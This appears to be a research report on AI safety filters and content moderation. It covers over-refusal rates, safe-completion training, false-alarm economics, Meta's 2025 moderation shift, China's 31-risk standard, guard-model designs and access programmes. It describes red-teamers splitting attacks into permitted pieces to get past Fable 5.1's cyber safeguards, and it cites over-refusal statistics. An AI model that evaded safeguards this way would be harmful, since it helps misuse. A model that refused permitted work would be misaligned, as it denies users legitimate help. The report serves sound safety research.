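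Some refusals are hard to classify as mistakes. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studies models that decline to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. Over-refusal benchmarks leave these cases out because the requests involve breaking a rule. A company that adds its own rules to a filter faces the same problem, since a refusal can be correct under its policy and still seem unreasonable to the user.

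### Does over-blocking weaken safety later?

Critics of strict filters argue that too many false alarms eventually make AI less safe because companies respond by loosening their filters, users move to models without filters, and reviewers stop taking alerts seriously. Only the first of these effects has much evidence behind it.

OR-Bench gives the best example of loosening. OpenAI's March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts, the June 2023 release refused 38%, and the January 2024 release refused 13%. But the January release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts, and Cui and colleagues consider it a less safe model. This fits the critics' account, although the figures don't show whether complaints caused the change.

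Loosening isn't inevitable, and it can be temporary. GPT-4 Turbo refused the same share of hard harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 release while being much safer, though it helped choose the benchmark's prompts. Google's models became stricter and safer. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 10% of the hard harmless prompts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88%. Anthropic had planned from the start to refine Fable 5's biology filter, so the filter's narrowing isn't clear evidence that complaints lead to loosening.

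The claim about users moving away is mostly conjecture. Moving would be easy, since some models refuse almost nothing. But Axios's report of users wanting to rely less on Claude is an anecdote about switching products and doesn't show that anyone became more dangerous. A biology student doesn't become a threat by moving to an unfiltered model. Someone seeking a weapon would have a reason to switch even if the filter never made a mistake. Any loss to safety would have to be indirect, for instance if careful developers lost the revenue or influence that lets them set standards.

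The claim about reviewers is also conjecture, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If one request in a million is dangerous and the filter operates at point 1, reviewers would see about 13,000 false alarms for every real case, and they would be unlikely to stay alert. A cascade can clear many of these false alarms before they reach a person.

Over-blocking also hinders outside research, which the usual argument leaves out. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* had to exclude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, from its main analysis because of refusals. The filter gave no reason for them, so the researchers couldn't investigate the cause. Outsiders therefore learned less about how the model handles risk.

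### Answering the safe part of a request

A system can avoid some of the trade-off by giving a partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had learned to judge whether a request looked malicious. Given two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely, it fully answered the technically worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

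In safe-completion training, the model can answer fully, give general information without usable detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. It first learns from examples of all three, then from reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for something that the policy only partly allows:

1. A complete and dangerous answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0.
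2. A bare refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1.
3. A general explanation with safe alternatives gets 0.6 and 1, so its reward is 0.6.

The third response scores highest, as OpenAI intended. But a more detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Its reward would be 0.72, so the formula can favour an answer with a small violation if it is helpful enough.

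Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal version when the user's intent was unclear. The two were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

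The gains were larger between the two products, o3 and GPT-5, although these models also differed in many other ways. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The gain of more than one point in helpfulness on malicious prompts may partly reflect how OpenAI's scale works. It gives a bare refusal the lowest score, 1, and gives safety advice a 2, even if the advice doesn't help with the task, so adding such advice to every refusal would raise the average. But outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new approach. In the controlled comparison, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's answer more helpful 30% of the time.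 They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal model's answers safe.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decisions about what to refuse but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Attackers can also exploit partial answers by collecting harmless-looking pieces and assembling them elsewhere. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split an attack into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

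Unlike the model it guards, a filter can't rewrite an answer to keep the safe part. The nearest equivalent is fallback, which makes each false alarm less harmful but doesn't reduce how many there are.

### When false alarms are worth the cost

Anthropic defends its broad blocks on biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, which makes many false alarms an acceptable price. Whether that is right depends on the numbers. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, H the average harm prevented by catching one, and C the cost of one false alarm. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

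p × (extra detection) × H > (1 − p) × (extra false alarms) × C

Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. If answering it has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, catching it prevents $1 million of expected harm. Suppose also that one request in a thousand breaks a brand rule and each violation costs the company $1. The table applies the curve from the start of this section to both rules. All the dollar figures are invented.

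| Rule and change of threshold | Cost of one false alarm | False alarms per extra catch | Their total cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, point 1 to point 2 | $0.10 | 250,000 | $25,000 | $1 million |
| Weapons, point 2 to point 3 | $0.10 | 2.1 million | $210,000 | $1 million |
| Weapons, point 1 to point 2 | $10 | 250,000 | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Brand rule, point 1 to point 2 | $0.10 | 250 | $25 | $1 |

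Anthropic's argument holds in the first two rows. If a false alarm only means a slightly worse answer from another model, even blocking 20% of harmless requests is worthwhile. The argument fails in the third row, where each false alarm costs $10, because the break-even cost for moving from point 1 to point 2 is about $4. The people a biology filter blocks most often also lose the most from each block. A medical researcher who loses an hour of work, for example, loses much more than $4.

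The harm prevented could also be much smaller than $1 million if the user can get the same answer from an unfiltered model. Nobody knows the true probability of a disaster, and an estimate five times lower would reverse the conclusion in the second row.

For the brand rule, lowering the threshold does 25 times more harm than good, even though brand violations are a thousand times more common than weapons requests. The brand and weapons rules therefore need different thresholds.

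A company can also apply different thresholds to different users. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If one in a thousand of those users' requests were dangerous, moving from point 1 to point 2 would cause 250 false alarms per extra catch. Even at $10 each, those false alarms would cost $2,500, while the extra catch would prevent $1 million of expected harm.

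## Policy sprawl in content moderation

Policy sprawl is growth in the number and variety of rules that one moderation system must enforce. Its effects are visible at social media companies, which have enforced long lists of unrelated rules for much longer than AI companies have. In 2025, Meta partly reversed this trend by focusing its automated systems on the most serious content. Mistaken removals fell and some kinds of harmful content became more common, but Meta's figures don't show whether it got better at catching the worst material. Cleaner evidence comes from experiments on people, who miss more when they look for two unlike threats at once than when they look for one, though only part of that effect carries over to software.

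### How platform rulebooks grow

Online communities tend to add rules as they grow. On Reddit, communities with fewer than ten posts and comments a day have 4.3 rules on average, while the largest have 9.3, according to *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025). *Governing online goods* (2022) found that older and larger communities in Minecraft and World of Warcraft also have more written rules. Moderators often write a rule only after an incident has shown the need for it, so rulebooks accumulate rules for past incidents, whether or not those incidents are related.

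Facebook published 27 pages of rules in April 2018, as Lev-Ram (2018) reported in *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines*. For *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, The New York Times obtained over 1,400 pages of the internal guidance that Facebook's moderators used and found gaps, biases and plain errors in it. Facebook had let extremist language spread in some countries while removing mainstream speech in others.

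Facebook also kept changing its guidance, altering one set of training slides on hate speech more than 20 times in five months, according to the technology news site Motherboard. Each time the company covered one unusual case, another appeared that the rules missed, and some changes required retraining moderators. In 2021, Twitter's rulebook was almost twice as long as Facebook's and more than 100 times as long as that of the messaging app Signal, according to Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms’ Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021).

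Users can lose track of the rules as well. Meta offers a short course to people who break a minor rule for the first time. Nearly half of those who answered a question about their violation said they hadn't known the rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

No platform appears to publish data on how its error rate changes with the number of rules it enforces. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation twice a year, including the accuracy of their automated systems. But comparing these reports across platforms can't isolate the effect of adding rules, because platforms with longer rulebooks also differ in their users, languages and software. The closest thing to a test is to compare a single platform's errors before and after it changes how much it enforces.

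### Meta's change of course in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes and too much censorship, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

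In December 2024, Meta removed millions of posts and other items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). Meta also said its enforcement systems had grown more complex over time.

Later reports show far fewer mistakes. They also estimate the prevalence of several kinds of harmful content, meaning the share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. The table covers violent and graphic content on Facebook, where the change was largest. It also draws on Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

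| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent content | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | Higher | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training for the reviewers who label samples |
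| Late 2025 | Little changed, apart from a brief software bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Spring 2026 | About 9% of removals | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By spring 2026, violent content was about three times as prevalent as before the change. Relabelling and events in the news each explain part of the increase, but Meta itself attributes some of it to the effort to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, and most other categories stayed level.

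A study of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers looks worse for Meta. Threats rose from 1,800 before the change to 7,600 after it, and bullying comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. These findings are compatible with Meta's, because abuse of a few hundred politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing the average across everything people see. The counts would also rise if lawmakers received more comments overall.

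### Why the results don't isolate the number of rules

A platform that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve, as Social Media Today pointed out. Removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If 15% of removals had been wrong in both periods, wrongful removals would have fallen by more than half, from 1.1 million to about 500,000.

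Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure because removing less doesn't automatically improve it. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. So the share of removals that were wrong fell by about half at most, while the number of mistakes in the US fell by more than three quarters. The two figures cover different regions, but they suggest that much of the drop in mistakes came from removing less.

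At the same time, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. Any of these changes could reduce mistakes without any change in the number of rules. Higher thresholds would be expected to produce the rise in violent content.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's new policies also changed what counts as a violation, including for hate speech, so the figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. If a platform starts to allow an insult that it used to ban, the measured prevalence of hate speech falls even though users see the same posts.

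The later figures are harder to interpret because the technology also improved. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, even though Meta had not cut the number of rules. Meta credits the drop to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Overall precision stayed at about 90%, so Meta apparently caught more of this content without making a larger share of mistakes.

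The most important missing figure is the share of severe content that Meta catches. The nearest substitute is the number of reports it sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for child abuse reports. That number rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the fourth. Meta's systems could have improved once they had fewer other things to look for, but the rise could equally reflect more abuse or more people sharing the same images. Nobody knows how much abuse Meta missed in either quarter.

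Meta could run a cleaner test by turning off the less severe rules for a random half of posts and leaving the thresholds, reviewers and software unchanged. It could then have specialists check a sample from each half for terrorism and child exploitation content that its systems had missed.

### People who search for two threats at once

Psychologists have run controlled tests of this kind on people, often using airport security because screeners have to look for several kinds of threat in each bag. In *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2010), 18 students examined X-ray images that each showed 12 objects. Half of the images contained one threat and the rest none. In separate blocks of trials, the students searched for guns and knives, for home-made bombs, or for all three.

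The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of separation used earlier for filters. The last column below converts each result into the share of threats a person would catch if they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images.

| What the students looked for | d′ | Threats caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guns and knives | 2.4 | 77% |
| Bombs | 2.2 | 71% |
| Both | 1.8 | 56% |

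Searching for both therefore made the students worse at telling dangerous images from harmless ones. Their overall tendency to answer "present" or "absent" didn't change measurably, so they hadn't just become more cautious or more willing to guess.

Godwin and colleagues also varied how often each kind of threat appeared. For some students, guns and knives appeared in 45% of images and bombs in 5%, or the reverse. Students missed guns and knives more often when these were rare. For bombs, the difference was clear only in a measure that combined speed with accuracy. Each group had six people. The researchers suggest that people set a separate threshold for each kind of threat and demand more evidence for the rare one. They warn that screeners who get good at finding common items, such as bottles of liquid, may miss explosives as a result.

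Practice doesn't remove the disadvantage of searching for two kinds of target at once. Menneer, Stroud and colleagues (2012), in *Search for two categories of target produces fewer fixations to target-color items*, gave untrained people 5,376 trials of X-ray search. Even at the end, those who searched for one kind of threat were faster and more accurate than those who searched for two. Eye tracking showed that people searching for two spent more of their time looking at objects whose colour matched neither, which may explain the difference.

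Searching for two targets also hurts performance more when they are less alike in features such as colour, according to earlier work summarised in *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*. People can search X-ray images for guns and knives as if they were one category, because the scanners show all metal in blue. By analogy, a moderator who already looks for threats might easily take on incitement to violence but lose more accuracy by also looking for counterfeit handbags.

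Splitting a task can reduce errors. In *Advantages and disadvantages of sequential vs. simultaneous search*, Hong, Maheshwari and Wolfe (2024) asked non-experts to search simulated scans for two signs of breast cancer, together or separately. When a scan contained both signs, people who searched for them together often stopped after finding one. Searching separately reduced these errors from 60% to 22% in flat images and from 67% to 32% in three-dimensional ones. However, it took longer on every scan, by 20% for flat images and 28% for three-dimensional ones. The results come from a poster on two fairly small experiments, with 34 and 31 participants.

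### How much of this applies to software

People are less accurate when they look for more than one target, partly for statistical reasons that also apply to software. In *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions*, 11 people looked for shapes that leaned left, right or either way. They were much less accurate when either direction counted. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the number of targets explained all the variation not due to other factors.

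The gap disappeared between searches that required the same number of comparisons. People were about as accurate when checking one shape against two targets as when checking two shapes against one target, both of which take two comparisons. In this simple task, then, people judged each shape as well as before but had more chances to make a mistake. The same is true of filters that share a false-alarm budget.

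The other difficulties that added rules create for people come from the limits of human vision and memory. A classifier with a separate score for each rule calculates every score for every message, and it doesn't stop after the first violation or slow down because of irrelevant objects. Guard models that take their rules as text are somewhat more like people, since language models follow instructions less reliably as the list grows.

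Software can also become less likely to flag rare targets, because it learns from its training data how common each kind is. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan. When 7% of the training examples were harmful, the filter caught 94.0% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. When half were harmful, it caught 96.2% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. The difference in detection is only three prompts out of 133, and the second training set was much smaller, but the direction matches the human results. This is much easier to correct in software than in a tired human screener, because an operator can lower the filter's threshold for the rare harm.

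In most moderation systems, people still review flagged posts and label the examples that train the classifiers. If reviewers miss more weapons content because they are also checking for spam and copied videos, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to miss it too.

### China's list of 31 risks

Governments can also add goals to a filter, and a company can't drop those when false alarms rise. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its Standardization Administration set out a long list in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. It names 31 risks in five groups:

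- eight violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image to promoting terrorism, violence or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or occupation
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement and unfair competition
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and harm to their health
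- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical information

Discussing the 2024 guidelines behind the standard, *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some of these concerns are widely recognised internationally, namely bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. None of the 31 entries names biological weapons or cyberattacks, although several are broad enough to cover them.

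Under the standard's testing guidance, companies should keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week. The political group has the highest minimum, at 200 keywords for each risk, followed by 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum. Classifiers used to check training data and generated content should cover all 31 risks, but the guidance doesn't specify whether to use one classifier or several.

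The guidance addresses over-refusal by requiring companies to have at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

Using a single pass mark for all the goals could hide a weakness in one of them. At least 90% of sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. A company's test bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups. If a service is tested on 2,000 questions, including 50 on terrorism, and gives harmful answers to those 50 but clean answers to the rest, it scores 97.5%. It could fail every question on four such risks, with 50 questions each, and still pass with 90%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

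It is unknown whether the standard changes how well filters catch severe harms. According to an introductory note to the English translation, fierce competition between Chinese AI companies may limit how far the stricter measures can be enforced.

### A guard model with a political category

Alibaba, whose cloud company helped draft the Chinese standard, makes Qwen3Guard, the guard model with a category for "politically sensitive topics". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes separate results for political content. The table shows F1 scores for Chinese-language requests. The first two tests are translations of general safety tests, and the third is Alibaba's own set of 1,412 political requests, 862 of which it labelled harmful.

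| Guard model | ToxicChat | WildGuard's test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.0% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 78.7% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 69.7% | 87.2% | 48.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 65.6% | 82.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.6% | 70.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 47.8% | 65.6% | 18.9% |

PolyGuard here is the multilingual guard model, not the benchmark with a similar name. The other models' low political scores aren't failures, since their developers never set out to block this content. Qwen3Guard does at least as well as the other models on the general tests if an operator picks its better mode for each test. It also catches nearly all the requests in two English sets made up entirely of harmful requests. So a guard model can have a political category and still be good at ordinary safety work.

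Qwen3Guard might have been better without the category, but Alibaba didn't train a version that leaves it out, and the models in the table differ in their training data as well as their rules. The company's results by category show that the model often failed at one added goal, identifying copyright violations correctly. Alibaba attributes this to how rare such violations are.

False alarms are the clearest sign that added goals can hurt a filter's performance. Chu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard's strict mode on 532 harmless prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and discussion board. It wrongly flagged 21 of them, or 3.9%, and 18 of the 21 concerned politics. Without those 18, the rate would have been 0.6%. One flagged prompt asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Qwen3Guard's written rule on politics covers only deliberate falsehoods, so the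 model seems to have learned a broader rule than its developers wrote. However, the researchers sorted the errors by topic, and the model may have flagged some of the political prompts under other categories.

An operator in Taiwan who can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts would exceed that limit on political topics alone. Qwen3Guard's loose mode would cut false alarms to about a third, but it lets through borderline content on every subject. Ignoring flags labeled political would be more precise. The operator would then lose detection of other harms only where the model had mislabeled a dangerous request as political.

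The results for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, show at most a correlation between political filtering and weak safeguards against other harms. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and its R1 model refused almost nothing in the RefusalBench biology test, but Mistral Large 3, from a French company, also refused almost nothing. R1 also came out before the standard, and the test measured refusals by the model itself rather than by a filter.

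## Designs and tests that protect core detection

A company can stop added goals from changing how its filter scores dangerous requests by giving severe harms their own classifier, or at least their own call to a guard model. A separate call can increase the text the guard model processes by as little as 9%. But users will still tolerate only so much filtering in total, even if the filters are separate. Nobody appears to have compared the main designs in a controlled test.

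### Four ways to arrange the filters

| Design | Interference it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for everything | None | Any change can affect every score |
| A separate classifier for each harm | Conflicts in training | More classifiers to build, run and test |
| A cheap screen, then a careful policy reader | Irrelevant policies, if the screen chooses what the reader sees | The reader never sees what the screen misses |
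| A separate judgement for each rule | Effects of neighbouring rules and their order | More calls, and more chances of a false alarm |

A single classifier for all categories takes the least compute to run, and training on one category can improve detection of related ones. But the categories share weights, so adding a brand rule could change how the classifier scores weapons requests. Model merging has the same drawback, since it also produces one set of weights.

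Separate classifiers avoid this, and business rules may need their own classifier anyway. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested whether guard models could tell when an AI agent's actions on the web broke a written policy. Llama Guard was right 42.6% of the time and Llama Guard 2 57.5%. Their F1 scores suggest Llama Guard flagged nearly everything and Llama Guard 2 almost nothing. PolicyGuard-4B, a small model trained for the task, was right 90.1% of the time and took half as long per example as the largest ShieldGemma model. These results favour a dedicated classifier over an existing safety filter, but they don't show that one classifier trained on both tasks would do worse.

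General filters also work better in some areas than in others. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock filter caught between 27% and 80% of harmful items, depending on the area. A company that uses separate filters could choose the best one for each area.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new monitor that looks for actions the user didn't authorise, such as destructive changes to data. It is separate from the monitor for biological and cyber misuse and runs alongside it. The new monitor's goal concerns safety, but a company could add an unrelated goal in the same way.

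### OpenAI's screen and policy reader

OpenAI's misuse monitor has two stages. OpenAI described an early version in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for the user:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology. It doesn't judge whether the content is dangerous.
2. If it does concern biology, a reasoning model decides which category of biological threat it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

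OpenAI set the first stage's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In testing it caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of the content it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model was tested on a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. It caught 83.8% of the risky content in that set, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

Multiplying the two detection rates would give a misleading overall rate, because the first test used content that resembled ordinary traffic and the second used hard cases. Even so, the reasoning model can't catch the 4% of biology content that the screen misses.

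GPT-6 Astra's first stage has several topic classifiers covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and any of them can send content to the second stage. This reduces misses but gives the slower second-stage model more content to process.

When a filter has unrelated goals, a screen could send questions about viruses to a biology policy and questions about a rival's prices to a brand policy. The model judging the virus question would then not read the brand rules. That benefit disappears if the second stage reads one long policy for everything. The topics also share computing power, although Anthropic's cascade shows that a screen can greatly reduce the total needed.

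### Judging one rule at a time

Rule-by-rule judging more than doubled gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average score in Zhang and colleagues' tests, mostly because of gains on rules with exceptions and conditions. It also removes the effect of rule order, which changed some verdicts in Li and colleagues' tests.

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, found a case where it did worse. The test has 225 requests to a technology company's AI system and nine policies, including bans on requesting session cookies and submitting code. Each forbidden request breaks exactly one policy, and an answer is correct only if it names just that policy. For an allowed request, the correct answer names none.

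The table shows results for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Model and method | Exactly right | Forbidden requests flagged under any policy | Allowed requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, all policies together | 55% | 92% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one policy at a time | 28% | 97% | 59% |
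| Llama 3.1 8B, one policy at a time | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, reworded | 53% | 30% | 19% |

Judging each policy separately made gpt-oss-120b flag more forbidden requests, but also more allowed ones. False alarms add up across policies as they do across separate filters. With a false alarm rate of 9.5% per policy, nine independent judgements would flag 59% of allowed requests.

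In the reworded version, the model first wrote a plan for carrying out the request, then judged whether the plan was associated with the forbidden action. Llama's accuracy rose from 0% to 53%, but it missed about 70% of the forbidden requests. A company that chose a method by accuracy alone could end up with a filter that misses most violations.

The two studies used different tests and wording, and gpt-oss-safeguard has extra training in applying policies. Neither study compared the methods at the same false positive rate, so it is unclear which method better separates forbidden requests from allowed ones.

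A model can also check its own work without a separate call for each rule. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on part of their test in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work in steps, its average score rose from 55.2% to 60.4%. On independent rules it gained only about one point, so the extra computing may add little for a simple list of unrelated goals.

### What separate calls cost

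Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 tokens of content against 20 policies of 500 tokens each, a length within the range that *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends.

1. One combined call reads the content once and every policy once: 1,000 + 20 × 500 = 11,000 tokens.
2. Twenty separate calls read the content 20 times: 20 × (1,000 + 500) = 30,000 tokens.

Separate calls therefore process 2.7 times as many tokens. The gap widens with longer content, and for a 10,000-token document, separate calls process 210,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

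A company can get much of the protection with far fewer tokens by moving only the severe-harm policies into a separate call. If five of the 20 policies concern severe harms, the call for those uses 3,500 input tokens and the call for the other 15 uses 8,500. The total of 12,000 is 9% more than a single combined call would use. The prompt for judging weapons requests doesn't include the brand rules, so adding another brand rule can't change the verdict.

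OpenAI publishes teen-safety policies as ready-made prompts covering six areas, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges. Developers can combine these prompts with other rules or run them separately.

### Thresholds and actions by severity

If each harm has its own score, a company can choose a separate threshold and a separate action for each one:

- **Block** content that could contribute to severe harm, using a low threshold.
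- **Fall back** to a less capable model when a request is probably legitimate but could be dangerous.
- **Log** minor violations for later review, and let the user continue.

Logging suits many unrelated goals because a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user. In the earlier example of ten filters sharing a 1% limit on wrongly blocked messages, the core filter's detection fell from 75% to 46%. If the other nine filters only log, the core filter can use the whole 1% and still catch 75%. Reviewers would have more false alarms to read, but they could check only a sample. Logging isn't enough for a rule that must stop content from reaching the user, such as a ban on reproducing copyrighted text.

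OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent distinguishes three levels of biological risk. Weaponisation covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual-use help, such as instructions for modifying a virus, could be used to research vaccines or to make a weapon. Low-risk content includes general scientific explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to avoid detailed, usable help with dual-use topics.

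GPT-6 Astra's safeguards can also pause an answer. If a classifier detects signs of harmful content in the model's activations, the system stops showing text while a second check runs, then resumes if the content is harmless. False alarms at this stage cause only a short delay for the user, so OpenAI can tolerate more of them.

Some evidence of misuse appears only over many conversations. OpenAI can respond to repeated suspicious requests by monitoring an account more closely, applying stricter filters or banning the user. This lets it act on a pattern without blocking everyone who sends one ambiguous message.

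If a guard model returns only "violation" or "safe", the company has to write severity levels into the policy or calculate a score from the model's output probabilities.

### Access programmes for verified users

An access programme lifts one restriction for people whose identity and work the company has checked. This reduces false alarms for the users most affected by them without loosening the filter for everyone else.

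OpenAI began testing a trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added tiers that give users more powerful abilities if they complete more verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI tells approved customers that its other safeguards still apply.

The programme can greatly increase how much permitted work a model completes. With standard access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to show that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access. Its completion rate for simulated attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, which suggests that many restrictions remained.

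Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, one for defenders, one for professionals who attack systems with permission to test them, and one for teams that test critical infrastructure such as power grids. Every tier bans extortion and mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filter still applies to approved security testers.

Separate scores make it much easier to relax a filter for one type of harm without weakening it for others. If one score covered both cyberattacks and biological weapons, raising the threshold for a security tester would also weaken the filter for biological weapons.

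With access programmes, an attacker who steals a verified user's account could gain the same permissions, so Anthropic requires security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Exceptions can also reach the wrong people, as happened with the mistaken exemption on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### The missing experiment

The experiment that would best show whether unrelated goals weaken a filter has six steps:

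1. Collect a fixed test set of severe harms, including jailbreaks, and a large fixed pool of harmless messages.
2. Measure the filter's detection rate with no unrelated policies.
3. Add unrelated policies in steps, for example one, four, 16 and 64. If the filter learns from examples, retrain it each time.
4. At each step, reset the threshold so that the severe-harm score flags the same share of harmless messages.
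5. Compare detection on the fixed test set, overall and for each harm.
6. Repeat the test with filler text of the same length in place of the added policies.

Replacing the added policies in a prompt with filler text of similar length separates the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of more rules. If detection falls equally with filler and with real policies, length is probably the cause. If it falls only with real policies, the rules are interfering. Researchers should also test the rules in several orders. For a filter that learns from examples, a better control is to add the same number of examples from its original categories.

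A second version of the test could hold the whole system's false positive rate fixed, including false positives from the added policies. Comparing the two versions would show how much detection the company loses because the added policies use up some of the allowed false positives, rather than because the classifier got worse.

### How many examples it needs

Suppose detection falls from 95% to 93%. To compare two separate groups of harmful examples, the number needed in each group is about

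n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5% (the significance level). The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real drop of this size (the test's power).

1. The two variance terms add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1126.
2. Multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives 0.883.
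3. Dividing by 0.02², or 0.0004, gives about 2,200 examples per group.

Finding a drop in detection from 95% to 94% would take more than 8,000 examples per group. But researchers can test both versions of the filter on the same examples, which usually reduces the number needed. If the new version missed 3% of examples that the old one caught, and caught 1% that the old one missed, about 780 examples would be enough to detect the net drop of two percentage points. Karne's set of 344 difficult requests would still be too small.

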